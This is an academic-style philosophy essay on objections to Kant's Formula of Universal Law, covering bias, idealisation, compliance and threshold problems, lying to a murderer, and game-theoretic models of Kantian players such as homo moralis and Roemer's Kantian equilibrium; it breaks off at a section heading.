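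Horkheimer must also explain why anyone should join this struggle. He denies that binding moral laws exist and says that people have no obligation to support his politics. He appeals instead to compassion and to the solidarity of those who suffer. *Horkheimer's Materialism vs Morals and Metaphysics*, an essay in the journal Margin Notes, argues that he nevertheless keeps the form of Kant's ethics while replacing its content. This seems right at least about his criticism of capitalism, because he uses a standard close to Kant's when he objects to passing off particular interests as universal.

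### Mills on ideal theory and race

The philosopher Charles Mills made a related criticism of much modern political philosophy. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), which Marey quotes, he objects to theories that describe an ideal society and treat the actual one as a mere deviation from it, not worth studying in its own right. Such theories tend to assume idealised individuals with idealised abilities, ideal institutions, a clear view of society and full compliance with the rules, and they contain little about oppression.

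Kant's test involves at least one of these assumptions, since everyone complies in the world of the universal law. The assumption that people see their society clearly is more relevant to Horkheimer's complaint about bias. Mills holds that oppression can distort what people know, so a person who sincerely tries to think of everyone may start from a false picture of who those people are and how they live.

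*Black Radical Kantianism* (Mills, 2017) proposes a version of Kant's ethics that starts from the experience of Black people in the modern world. Mills describes a society that has divided people into white persons and Black "sub-persons", who are denied the full standing of persons, and asks what respect for oneself and others requires under those conditions. For a Black railway porter under segregation, self-respect might mean refusing to answer to "boy", a problem a white passenger never faces. Mills also describes the state as a racial state and asks what corrective justice would require of it.

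All employers could follow the maxim "hire the best-qualified applicant" without contradiction, and it does not mention race. But if a town has kept Black children out of its good schools for fifty years, employers who follow it will give most of the good jobs to white applicants. An employer who does not know about the schools will sincerely think that he treats everyone alike. Mills's approach would require him to consider the town's history and ask what he owes to applicants whom the town prevented from qualifying.

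Critics have also asked whom Kant meant by "everyone". *Reinventing Kant?* (2022) reports the standard view that Kant changed his mind about race and eventually reaffirmed that all people are equal, and contrasts it with the work of Mills and the philosopher Robert Bernasconi, who find a persistent racism in Kant's writings. The Formula of Universal Law does not mention race, so readers can apply it to all human beings whatever Kant believed. But Huseyinzadegan (2022), in *Charles Mills' 'Black Radical Kantianism' as a Plot Twist for Kant Studies*, warns against treating Mills's proposal as a mere upgrade of Kantian ideal theory. The example of the employer suggests why, since his rule already covers Black applicants and still works against them.

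### Abstraction and idealisation

O'Neill shares much of this suspicion, but she thinks critics often blame abstraction when the fault lies in idealisation. *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (O'Neill, 1989) distinguishes the two. Abstraction leaves something out, so that the reasoning does not depend on whether it is true. Idealisation relies on something that is false of the people concerned. For example, a law against selling rotten meat abstracts from whether customers can read. A law that allows the sale of any meat with an honest label idealises the customers, because it protects only those who can read the label.

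O'Neill's own test case is poor women in poor economies. They depend on others but lack the security that dependence is supposed to bring. They also provide for children and other people who are even weaker, and their income fluctuates with distant markets. A theory for self-sufficient individuals who freely pursue their own plans does not describe these women and makes them look defective. O'Neill finds a subtler idealisation in Rawls. At one point he treats the people behind his veil of ignorance as heads of families, which assumes that some just form of family lets one member represent the interests of the others. That assumption is exactly what is in question for a woman whose husband controls her wages.

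O'Neill also does not want to base justice on the traditions of each community, since many traditions confine women to the home. She recommends abstract principles that apply to everyone, followed by judgements that consider people's actual circumstances. Such a principle may even require treating people differently. For example, a principle of not leaving people destitute might call for a pension in one village and a well in another.

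Rich and poor people can be under the same law even if it requires them to do different things, which partly answers the complaint that the test yields no common answer. Herman's argument for mutual aid is an abstraction in O'Neill's sense, because it uses only the fact that human beings cannot guarantee their independence, which is true of rich and poor alike. So they can agree on a duty to help while owing very different amounts.

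The distinction does less to answer the complaint about bias. It shows that an abstract principle need not favour the powerful, but the rich man and the beggar still have to judge how to apply it, and Horkheimer expects them to disagree about that. A person who uses the test also has to work out what would happen if everyone acted on his maxim. If Horkheimer is right that people in a competitive economy often cannot do this, then the test idealises what ordinary people know when it is treated as a procedure for them to use.

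Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, criticises Mills for adopting the idea of abstraction without idealisation. She argues that the idea takes too little account of how power influences people's judgements about whose experiences and interests matter. In practice, the people who decide which facts to leave out are seldom poor women. O'Neill could still say that a theory is mistaken if it relies on something false about such women, so the objection does not refute the distinction between abstraction and idealisation, but a theorist may not notice the mistake.

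### Kant's duty to enter a state

Kant agrees with Horkheimer that good intentions are not enough, and he does not expect private conscience to settle conflicts over property. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he says that even well-disposed people are insecure without a state, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to him. If I fence off a field and call it mine, my decision alone cannot oblige you to keep out. As Marey explains, Kant thinks only a collective will, which unites everyone and can enforce its laws, makes justice between us possible. People who cannot avoid dealing with one another therefore have a duty to live together under public law.

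In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls these duties juridical, meaning that legislation can impose them from outside, unlike the duty to help others. Applying this to poverty, he says the state may tax the wealthy to support people who cannot meet their most basic needs, and should not rely only on voluntary contributions. The wealthy owe this support because they depend on the commonwealth's protection. Some interpreters think such support serves only to prevent unrest. Mikalsen, in *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, prefers to treat it as a matter of right.

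This is Kant's best answer to the complaint that he addresses individuals when institutions have to change. The tax changes Horkheimer's fourth example, because the beggar can eat regardless of what the rich man believes about large contributions. It also solves the problem of the ten households, since the state can collect from all of them and make sure that every family gets something. Horkheimer would not be satisfied, because Kant's state protects private property and so preserves the conflict of interests that Horkheimer wants to abolish. But that is an argument about which institutions are just, and it does not show that Kant ignored institutions.

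The state only partly solves the problem of biased answers. A law on wages gives the mill owner and the union secretary the same rule, though they still disagree about its effects. The law's fairness depends on who makes it, and Kant denied the vote to women, servants, apprentices and others who depended on someone else for their living. He required that the laws let people work their way up to full citizenship, but by his criterion most mill workers would have had no say in the wage law. Present-day Kantians can drop this restriction, and the idea of a will that unites everyone seems to require them to. Even then, a majority can write its own position into the law, as the voters of a racial state do.

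In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant also gave lawmakers the standard that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. In his example, landowners cannot call a proportionate war tax unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, but they can object if the state taxes some of them and exempts others of the same rank. The standard rules out open favouritism, and legislators can apply it without agreeing about economics. It does not determine whether the tax rate should be 5% or 50%, or how much a weaver should earn.

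### Beneficence and unjust wealth

Horkheimer complains that Kant ignores the contradictions in society, but he does not discuss a remark in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:454) that comes close to his own view. Kant says there that people who have the means to be generous mostly owe their wealth to the injustice of the government, which has favoured some over others and so created an inequality that makes the others need help. He then asks whether a rich man's help, on which he prides himself, really deserves to be called beneficence.

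Suppose a landowning family gives its tenants coal every winter. If the tenants are cold because a corrupt government let the family's grandfather seize their land, the coal looks more like a small repayment than a gift. The family would not learn this from the Formula of Universal Law, because their maxims of giving coal to cold tenants and of collecting the rent both pass the test. They need Kant's theory of just government to see that some of what they are giving away may not rightfully be theirs.

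In *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, Loriaux identifies several weaknesses in beneficence as a response to inequality. The duty has no fixed extent, nobody can enforce it, and it places the receiver in an inferior position to the giver. Above all, a person can fulfil it only if background conditions are just, because otherwise he may be giving people what they were already entitled to.

In this remark, Kant therefore concedes much of the complaint about institutions, and his theory of the state answers it. The remark also gives the rich man a reason to distrust his sincere opinion that large contributions do harm, since he has more to lose than he thought if the opinion is false. But it does not show him which part of his fortune comes from injustice, so he may accept that most wealth has such origins and honestly believe that his own does not.

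## Acting on universal rules when others break them

Laws and taxes can get most people to keep a rule, but some will always break it. Kant's test has the agent imagine a world in which everyone follows the agent's maxim, but the agent must act in a world that includes liars, raiders and people who won't make the effort. Kant knew that others would break the rules and thought this made no difference to what morality requires. His view is hard to accept for a pacifist who lives among aggressors or a householder who finds a murderer at the door.

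### Pacifism among aggressors

Suppose a woman's maxim is never to use violence, in order to promote peace. If everyone acted on it, nobody would attack anybody, so she can both conceive of that world and will it, and her maxim passes the universalisability test. Suppose she also commands the guard of a village that raiders visit every autumn. If she keeps to her maxim, she lets them burn the village, and they have no reason to stay away next year.

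Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection. *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (Podgorski 2018) explains it for a simple form of rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow whichever rules would make things go best if everyone followed them. Some of those rules are very poor guides when not everyone follows them. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold 2024) counts Kant's law-of-nature formula and Scanlon's contractualism among the theories at risk. So Scanlon's question about what people could reasonably reject, which helped with the hotel owner's case, does not by itself help with the village's.

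Kant's formula doesn't make pacifism a duty, so the objection shows less than it may seem to. Passing the test only makes a maxim permissible, and "use violence only to stop violence" passes too. If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would start a fight, so nobody would need to stop one. But the formula still permits the commander to choose pacifism and let the village burn, because both maxims lead to the same peaceful world when everyone follows them.

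### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Altruistic Motives", Kant imagines a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in your house. Kant says you must not lie. The victim may have slipped out without your knowing. If you answer with what you believe to be true, the neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches the house. If you lie and say that the victim is out, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him. Kant thinks people could then justly accuse you of causing the victim's death.

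Kant takes a similar view in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. A servant, on his master's orders, tells a watchman at the door that the master is not at home. The master slips away and commits a crime that the watchman would have prevented by arresting him. Kant holds the servant partly to blame.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, finds two claims in these passages. The first is that nobody may ever tell a lie, and the second is that a liar is responsible for everything that follows from the lie, however unforeseeable. She explains the second claim through Kant's view of agency. A person who tells the truth leaves the next decision to the listener, whereas a liar tries to make that decision for him and so becomes responsible for the results. This makes Kant's position intelligible, although telling the truth may still endanger the man hiding upstairs.

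Korsgaard argues that the Formula of Universal Law permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. On her practical reading, most lies fail the test because nobody would believe them if everyone told them. But the murderer hides his purpose and assumes you don't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone always lied to murderers, he would still expect you to tell him the truth, so the lie would still work. The liar's policy has to be to say whatever conceals the truth, because a suspicious murderer could work out where his victim was from someone who always said the opposite of the truth. Korsgaard grants that the maxim evades the test more than it passes it. She says the murderer has put himself in "a morally unprotected position".

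The Formula of Humanity gives a different answer. As Korsgaard reads it, we may not treat people in ways they cannot possibly assent to, and people can assent only if they know what is happening and have some power to stop it. Suppose a lender knows that a borrower's promise is false but hands over the money anyway. He is making a gift while pretending to accept a promise, so he has not accepted a false promise. Nobody can assent to a lie while being deceived by it, so the formula rules out every lie, including the lie to the murderer.

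### Korsgaard's two levels

Kant thought his formulas were equivalent. Korsgaard concludes that the Formula of Humanity is stricter than the Formula of Universal Law, and she gives them different roles. She draws on Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which assumes that everyone will act justly, and the theory of what to do when they don't. On her account, people should live up to the Formula of Humanity in ordinary life. When doing so would make them tools of evil, they may treat it as a goal to work towards, but they must still not do anything the Formula of Universal Law forbids. She finds a precedent in Kant's account of war, which allows nations to fight but gives them rules that keep peace as the long-term aim.

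The ideal still guides people who depart from it. Korsgaard cites Cardinal Newman's suggestion that one should knock the murderer down and call the police. Kant would probably prefer this to lying, because he thinks a lie violates a person's autonomy more directly than force does. The ideal also explains why a decent person may regret a justified lie. Once the lie is permissible, the householder has reasons to tell it, because he has a duty to help the victim and a duty to himself not to let a murderer exploit his honesty.

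Korsgaard tests her view on a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who meet his criteria for a gift. You know what he is doing, and you lie to qualify. He doesn't know that you know, so this lie would also work if everyone told it. Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show it to be impermissible, though she thinks no duty favours it and that you should tell him you have seen through him. This seems too lenient, since the money would otherwise go to someone who meets the criteria. She could reply that people may lie only to frustrate a deceiver's plan, and that you are profiting from his. But that restriction does not come from the Formula of Universal Law, because lies that frustrate a deceiver's plan and lies that profit from it both pass its test.

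Korsgaard admits that her argument for lying no longer applies if the murderer announces his purpose, because such murderers would stop believing the answers if everyone lied to them. She thinks you should then refuse to answer, and may lie only if he uses force to get an answer. Her view therefore gives a murderer who admits his purpose more protection from lies than one who hides it. The exception for force is also hard to fit into her scheme, because a threat doesn't make a lie that everyone tells more believable, and the Formula of Universal Law is supposed to bind in all circumstances.

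Her own wording suggests a way out. If your purpose is only to conceal the truth, your maxim succeeds as a universal law, because a murderer who doesn't believe anyone still learns nothing. But if silence would give the victim away, you may need the murderer to believe that the victim has gone to the station, and then your maxim fails. It is odd for the permissibility of the lie to depend on whether the murderer has to believe it. Korsgaard has a better explanation, drawn from the Formula of Humanity, that you may resist a liar or an attacker because he is trying to use you. Kant calls such a lie "a weapon of defense" in his *Lectures on Ethics*. This explanation covers both murderers and leaves out the philanthropist, but it means the exception comes from the formula that is supposed to be stricter.

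Other critics reject one level or the other. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law already condemns the lie, so neither of Korsgaard's formulas would permit it. Parfit doubts that the Formula of Humanity condemns every lie. He imagines that you ask me whether Grey committed a murder. If I told you the truth, you could not hide that you knew it from Grey, who would kill you. You cannot consent to my lie at the time, but you would if you could, much as an unconscious patient would consent to surgery. Parfit therefore thinks Kant should ask what people could rationally consent to. This test would permit my lie to you, but it is less clear that a murderer could rationally consent to a lie that foils him.

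### Keeping a rule if enough others do

The commander of the village guard could avoid her problem by mentioning other people's conduct in her maxim, since their conduct is one of her circumstances. "Use violence only to stop violence" is one such conditional maxim. A more general form is "keep the rule if enough others do". This maxim protects cooperative people from exploitation, and it passes the test if everyone who follows it ends up keeping the rule, though they may not.

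Suppose two towns, each with 100 households, suffer a drought. Every household in both towns has the maxim of leaving its garden dry if at least 60 others did so the week before. In the first town, 75 households happen to save water in the first week. Everyone sees that enough others have done so, and from then on all 100 save. In the second town only 50 save at first. Nobody sees 60 others saving, so in the second week everyone waters the garden, and they go on doing so until the reservoir is empty. Both towns have followed the same maxim perfectly. (Game theorists would call both outcomes stable if no household could gain by changing its conduct alone.)

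Kant's test requires a person to imagine the world in which everyone acts on the maxim, but two such worlds are possible here, and a rational person could will only one of them. The households could add "and save in the first week whatever the others do" to their maxim. If everyone followed the longer maxim, both towns would keep their water. In a town where only 50 households followed it and the rest never saved, the 50 would stop saving after a week. That may be reasonable, since letting their gardens dry out would not save the reservoir.

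Conditions of this kind suit rules whose benefits depend on many people keeping them, but they don't suit every rule. For example, a lender gets his money back when a borrower keeps a promise to repay, even if many other borrowers break theirs, so other people's dishonesty doesn't excuse that borrower from repaying.

*Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* (2012), a blog post on a draft of *On What Matters*, summarises another problem that Parfit raises. If maxims can include conditions, a maxim of unrestricted retaliation may also pass the test. Suppose the commander resolves never to use violence unless someone else does, and then to kill as many people as she can. If everyone followed this maxim, nobody would strike first, so the second half would never take effect. But in the actual world somebody always strikes first, so the maxim would permit her to commit a massacre.

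Parfit therefore revises Kant's formula. A person must be able to will that everyone follow her maxim rather than nobody, and that any smaller number of people follow it rather than nobody. The revised formula excludes the massacre, because a world with a few aggressors and a thousand unrestricted retaliators is worse than one without the retaliators. It excludes absolute pacifism for similar reasons.

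But the revision seems to exclude good maxims too. Suppose a village needs 1,000 sandbags to keep out a flood, and each of its 100 inhabitants can fill ten without much trouble. If only 20 people do their share, their 200 bags hold back no water and they lose a night's sleep for nothing. It would then be better if nobody acted on the maxim of doing one's share. The villagers could make the maxim conditional on enough others turning up, but then they might each wait for the rest, like the people in the second town.

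*Climb every mountain?* argues that Parfit's way of handling different levels of acceptance faces a fatal objection, and proposes a "variable-rate" rule utilitarianism instead. Podgorski thinks people who replace full compliance with partial compliance underestimate the problem, which he traces to judging rules by what happens in worlds distant from our own.

### A lawn that survives thirty crossings

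The commander's difficulty is that too few people follow her maxim. Parfit's Threshold Objection instead concerns acts that are harmless until too many people do them. His example is Kant, who had no children and devoted himself to philosophy. Kant did no harm, since few people live like that, but his maxim fails as a universal law.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge suggested asking instead what would happen if everyone believed the act was permissible. Most people would presumably still want children, so the childless philosopher passes. This version of the test doesn't help when nearly everyone wants to do the act. Suppose 100 people pass a lawn every day on their way to work. Crossing it saves a minute, and the grass survives up to 30 crossings a day. Everyone would rather keep the lawn than save the minute.

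| Maxim | Crossings if all 100 follow it | What the walkers need |
|---|---|---|
| Cross when it saves me time | 100 | Nothing |
| Cross if fewer than 30 others do | 30 | Knowledge of what the others will do |
| Cross on a private one-in-five chance | About 20, and over 30 on fewer than one day in a hundred | Honest use of the dice |
| Cross on my three days in ten | 30 | Someone to run the rota |

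The maxim "Cross the lawn when it saves me time" involves no contradiction in conception, because all 100 walkers would save time by following it. It fails the universalisability test because if they all crossed, they would destroy the lawn, which none of them can will. On a public holiday, however, only 20 people pass, and they can all follow the maxim without damaging the lawn.

"Cross if fewer than 30 others do" passes the test, but nobody can apply it. A walker who arrives at eight in the morning cannot know how many people will cross by evening. If all 100 expect a quiet day, all 100 will cross. If the town put a counter at the gate, the first 30 people each day would cross and the other 70 would walk round. The lawn would survive, but the short cut would always go to people who set out early, such as a nurse on the early shift, and a waiter who started at noon would never get to use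 it.

A walker who rolls a ten-sided die and crosses on a one or a two doesn't have to predict anything. If each person had a three-in-ten chance of crossing, more than 30 would cross on about 45% of days, so the walkers need a lower chance as a safety margin. That margin covers only a little cheating. If 15 of the 100 always cross and the rest keep to the dice, more than 30 cross on about two days in three.

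A rota or a public lottery solves the problem fairly and wastes no crossings. But a person cannot act on "cross on my three days in ten" until somebody has drawn up the list, told newcomers about it and decided what to do about people who cross out of turn. Until then, a single walker can only help set up the scheme and stay off the grass. This resembles Kant's view that people who cannot avoid one another have a duty to enter a state.

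Parfit considers a simpler reply to threshold cases, which is to include the threshold in the maxim, as in "have no children as long as enough other people do". He answers that a fanatic might hold the maxim without that condition. The fanatic's maxim is then mixed, as "never lie" is, so Parfit again proposes testing what a person is doing, by asking whether we could will that everyone do it "in similar circumstances, if they can". If the circumstances include the fact that plenty of other people are having children, the fanatic does no wrong. In the lawn case, this again raises the question of what a walker can know.

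Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, argues that his title question is the right objection to free-riding, but that moral theorists were wrong to extend it to all acts. A person who crosses the lawn whenever it suits her benefits from the restraint of those who walk round, and they can fairly put the question to her. Nobody is taking advantage of the commander's restraint in that way, and the raiders' victims have a different complaint. This division is attractive, but Kant could not accept it, because he presents his formula as the supreme principle of all morality.

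### Forschler's false positives

Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, thinks all these troubles come from one slip in the *Groundwork*. Kant starts from a sound requirement on judgements: if my circumstances and purpose justify my act, they would justify the same act for anyone, in any possible situation in which they recur. Philosophers call this moral supervenience. In stating the Formula of Universal Law, Kant replaces it with a requirement about practice, that I be able to will a world in which everyone acts as I do. Let W mean "I can will that" and Mx mean "x follows maxim M". The two requirements are then:

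- Universal practice: W(for all x, Mx), where x covers everyone in a single world.
- Supervenience: for all x, W(Mx), where x covers every possible agent in every possible world.

If I can will that any possible agent follow a maxim, whatever other people are doing, then I can will that everybody in one world follow it. The reverse does not hold, so a maxim may pass Kant's test and still be bad. Forschler adds that the test changes the agent's circumstances. To apply it, I consider what I could will if my choice would make everyone else choose likewise, but nobody is ever in that position. He concludes that Kant makes the will depend on a contingent condition, and that this dependence is the heteronomy Kant wants to exclude.

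In some of Forschler's examples, the harm disappears when everyone complies. One is absolute pacifism, and another is "drive on the left, to arrive safely", which he takes from Russell Hardin. Everyone could follow this maxim without colliding, but a person who follows it in France will probably kill somebody. A third is to divide the help needed by the number of people able to give it, and to give exactly that much. If only 20 villagers turn up to fill sandbags and each goes home after filling their share of ten bags, the village floods, even if they could have finished the wall by filling 50 each.

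Forschler reports that Kantians often reply that nobody really holds such maxims, and that English drivers, for example, keep left because other people there do. He answers that this shows only that common sense is stricter than Kant's formula, since both driving maxims pass. O'Neill could say that keeping left is merely a way of carrying out an underlying intention to drive safely, but Forschler thinks we can stipulate a driver for whom keeping left is fundamental. Such a driver is about as unlikely as the thief who waits for a woman in white with strawberries, but the pacifist and the villager who feels he has done his share are more plausible.

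In another kind of example, universal compliance still leaves a risk of harm. A man rolls six dice every morning, and if he gets six sixes, he kills one person that day, provided he can gain by it. The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656. If everyone in a town of 46,656 people followed his maxim, there would be at most about one killing a day, and each resident's yearly risk would be roughly 0.8%. Most people could still achieve most of their aims, and the man could still profit from his murder. His maxim therefore passes the test if a maxim fails only when it makes our ends impossible to achieve.

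Forschler thinks many people who damage the environment follow maxims of this form, because each act causes a small or merely possible harm to a great many people. But Parfit counts pollution and overfishing among the successes of Kant's formula. They differ because Parfit supposes that we cannot rationally will what would be worse for us, while Forschler is criticising the stricter idea that we cannot will what makes our ends impossible. A Kantian might answer the dice case with Herman's argument that no rational person can will away what his true needs require, however small the risk. But a law that lets people drive cars also exposes everyone to a small risk of death, and it is hard to accept cars and reject the dice without comparing their risks and benefits.

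Forschler repairs Kant's test in two ways. First, we must be able to will that any agent follow the maxim whatever other people are doing. Second, the more a maxim lowers the probability of achieving our rational ends, the more that counts against it, with making them impossible as the extreme case. "Drive on the left" then fails because it would cause collisions where others drive on the right, while "follow the local convention" passes. The dice maxim fails because each additional person who follows it makes everyone less safe.

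The repair also separates harmless opportunism from free-riding. One passenger takes a seat on a train if one is free, and another travels without a ticket as long as enough people pay to keep the trains running. Everyone could follow either maxim, since those who come too late don't act on it. But the more people take empty seats, the more passengers get what they want, whereas each fare-dodger makes it slightly less likely that the railway can pay for its trains. The lawn is harder to classify. The first 30 crossings help the walkers and hurt nobody, so the nurse who always gets the short cut passes a test that measures only how likely people are to achieve their ends.

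Forschler acknowledges that his repair may turn Kant's ethics into a form of consequentialism. The repair also gives up Kant's claim that people can work out what to do without knowing how the world works. For example, a driver arriving by ferry in a foreign port would have to find out which side of the road people use there before deciding where to drive.

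## Universalising in games between unequal players

Forschler's repair of Kant's test measures how much a maxim lowers people's chances of achieving their ends. Economists have gone further and turned "what if everyone did that?" into formulas. They describe a situation as a game, in which each player chooses an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions. A selfish player takes the others' actions as given and chooses whatever is best for her. When every player does this, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only her own action. A Kantian player, as these economists define her, considers what her payoff would be if the others acted as she does. The meaning of this is clear when the players are equal, but when they are unequal, economists have to define what counts as acting in the same way.

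### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person who is partly selfish and partly Kantian. If π(x, y) is the payoff from choosing x when the other player chooses y, this person maximises

(1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x)

The first term uses the payoff she actually gets, and the second uses the payoff she would get if the other player did the same. The number k, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she considers only the universalised payoff. She does not believe the other player will copy her. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that the formula has much the same effect as magical thinking, the false belief that one's choice influences the other player's, but a player can follow it without deceiving herself.

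In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **She defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3k to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if k exceeds 1/3. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, so she cooperates only if k exceeds 1/2.

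A player with a k of 0.4 therefore cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, because defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and she needs a higher k to resist the larger gain. If two such players meet and each has to choose one action outright, one exploits the other. If they can randomise, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k) by Alger and Weibull's formula, which is about 43% when k is 0.4. Two players with the same k always defect if k is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more.

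A player with a k of 1 ignores what the other player is going to do, so others can do worse with her than with an egoist. An example from Alger and Weibull can be told as a story about two people meeting at a door. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, but if both go or both wait, they get nothing. The best rule for both to follow is to toss a coin. If a fully Kantian visitor follows this rule in a country where everyone always goes first, then half the time she and the other person both go and get nothing. A selfish visitor would always wait, because 1 is better than nothing, so the inhabitants would rather meet him. The Kantian visitor resembles Forschler's driver who keeps left in France.

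### One rule for both roles

The players in these games have the same options and payoffs. Alger and Weibull extend the theory to unequal roles by supposing that each person is equally likely to get either role and chooses a rule for both before learning which one she has.

They apply this to a rich person who can give money to a poor one. Suppose one has 100 and the other has 20, and well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. A player with a k of 1 then adopts the rule of giving 40 when she is rich, which leaves both with 60. With a k of 1/2 she gives 20, and with 0.2 or less she gives nothing. Her rule works as insurance against being poor herself, so she can adopt it without caring about the poor person or about fairness.

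The result depends on her having an equal chance of being either player. If her chance of being the rich one were three in four, she would give 10 by the same calculation even with a k of 1, and if it were above five in six, she would give nothing. The model therefore avoids Sidgwick's objection about the secure man who prefers a law of non-help without answering it, because it assumes that nobody is secure when choosing a rule.

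Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, use the same device for shoppers who differ in how much they want a polluting product and in how moral they are. A shopper universalises a rule that says when to buy, given the price, what the product is worth to her and what she knows about the damage. In a large population, she buys if the product is worth more to her than its price plus k times the environmental cost, where k measures how moral she is. Suppose a flight costs 100 and causes 40 of environmental damage, shared by everyone. A shopper with k = 1/2 flies if she values the trip at more than 120. She might fly to her mother's funeral but not to a beach, and she can will that everyone use her rule.

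This handles differences in need better than universalising "fly" or "don't fly" would, but it handles differences in wealth badly. The model subtracts prices directly from valuations, so a unit of money counts the same for everyone. A rich man may value a weekend at the beach at 500 and fly, while a poor woman who cannot spare more than 110 misses the funeral.

Fosgerau and Weibull also show that the world a moral shopper imagines depends on the law. Suppose the government adds a tax of 40 to the ticket and returns the revenue to the whole population. If everyone followed her rule, each extra flight would cause the public 40 in damage and bring it 40 in revenue. These cancel out, so a shopper who knows this flies if the trip is worth more than the new price of 140, just as an egoist would. A shopper who doesn't know that the revenue is returned is too cautious and flies only if the trip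 is worth more than 160. For a population of shoppers like her, the best tax is 20. If the government instead caps total emissions, extra purchases only raise the price of permits. With a tight enough cap, there is an equilibrium in which people who understand the system and have a k below 1 behave selfishly. The background facts in the test therefore include tax law, and two equally moral people may act differently because only one of them knows that the revenue is returned.

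### Where the degree of morality comes from

Alger and Weibull argue that evolution would favour a k equal to what they call the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely people with a rare trait are than everyone else to meet others who have it. For siblings who inherit their values from one parent or the other at random, the index is 1/2. For strangers who meet purely by chance, it is 0, and *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that evolution then produces an ordinary egoist. The paper also objects that if payoffs are sums of money, homo moralis still cares only about outcomes, which leaves several experimental findings unexplained.

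Alger and Weibull's model also predicts that if people can recognise each other's group but not each other's values, there will be some morality within groups and none between them. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that evolution supports universal morality. Alger and Weibull mention language, ethnicity, nationality and religion as possible applications, which they say may be controversial. People in the model would universalise only within their own group, like the caste member who helps his caste and refuses everyone else. The model might explain why such conduct is common, but it doesn't justify it.

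### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2018), the economist John Roemer keeps players self-interested and changes how they choose, rather than adding morality to their preferences. Each player asks which action she would like everyone to take. If the players are alike, they all give the same answer, and Roemer calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium.

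He proves that such an equilibrium is efficient in games where each player is always hurt, or always helped, when the others do more. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Fishing on a shared lake, a situation in which researchers have also placed language models, illustrates the proof. Suppose each person would most like everyone to fish for six hours a day, and they all do. Now suppose some unequal arrangement were better for somebody and worse for nobody. The person who fished least under it would be no worse off than when everyone fished for six hours, and she would gain if the others cut back to her hours. She would therefore prefer everyone to fish for her hours rather than six, which contradicts the first assumption.

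Between equals, universalising gives much the same results as concern for others. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) compares it with Berge equilibrium, in which players look after one another's payoffs, as the Golden Rule recommends. The paper cites a proof that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, efficient Berge equilibria are generally Kantian equilibria too. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) shows that even for two equal players, finding the best common rule is computationally intractable in general when players may randomise. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns Kantian equilibria, but only in symmetric games.

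### Two unequal farmers

Suppose two farmers pay for a flood bank. The first has a large farm by the river and gains 4 from each unit of work that either of them pays for. The second has a small farm on higher ground and gains 1. Paying for x units costs a farmer x²/2, so each further unit is harder to afford than the last. If they pay for x₁ and x₂ units, farmer i gets

aᵢ(x₁ + x₂) − xᵢ²/2, with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1

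If both are selfish, each pays for units until one more would cost as much as it brings in. The first farmer pays for 4 units and the second for 1, and their payoffs are 12 and 4.5.

The two farmers answer Roemer's simple question differently. The first would like both of them to pay for 8 units, and the second would like both to pay for 2. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, says that a simple equilibrium typically doesn't exist in such games. He therefore asks instead whether any player would like everyone to *change* their contributions in the same way. In the multiplicative version, which Roemer (2010) introduced, everyone multiplies their contribution by the same factor. In the additive version, everyone adds the same amount to their contribution.

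Multiplying both contributions slightly gains a farmer aᵢ(x₁ + x₂) and costs him xᵢ², in proportion to the size of the change. Neither farmer wants a change when these are equal:

x₁² = 4(x₁ + x₂) and x₂² = x₁ + x₂

So x₁ is twice x₂, and the contributions are 6 and 3. If both contributions rise by the same small amount, farmer i's benefit per unit added is 2aᵢ and his cost is xᵢ. These are equal under the additive rule, so the contributions are 8 and 2.

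| What "the same change" means | Contributions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No universalising (selfish play) | 4 and 1 | 12 and 4.5 |
| Multiply everything each pays | 6 and 3 | 18 and 4.5 |
| Add the same amount | 8 and 2 | 8 and 8 |
| Multiply only what each pays above the selfish level | about 6.5 and 2.6 | about 15.2 and 5.8 |

All three Kantian outcomes are efficient, but they divide the gains very differently. Under the multiplicative rule, the first farmer gets all of the improvement over selfish play, while the second pays three times as much as before and is no better off. Under the additive rule, the first farmer does worse than if both had been selfish. He could reasonably call the additive rule unfair, and the second farmer could say the same of the multiplicative rule. Neither would be making an exception of himself, since each would be applying one rule to both farmers.

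If the farms were equal, with a gain of 2 per unit for each farmer, each would pay for 4 units under both rules. The ambiguity in "the same" therefore makes no difference between equals, but it determines who benefits when people's needs differ.

### Choosing the scale and the starting point

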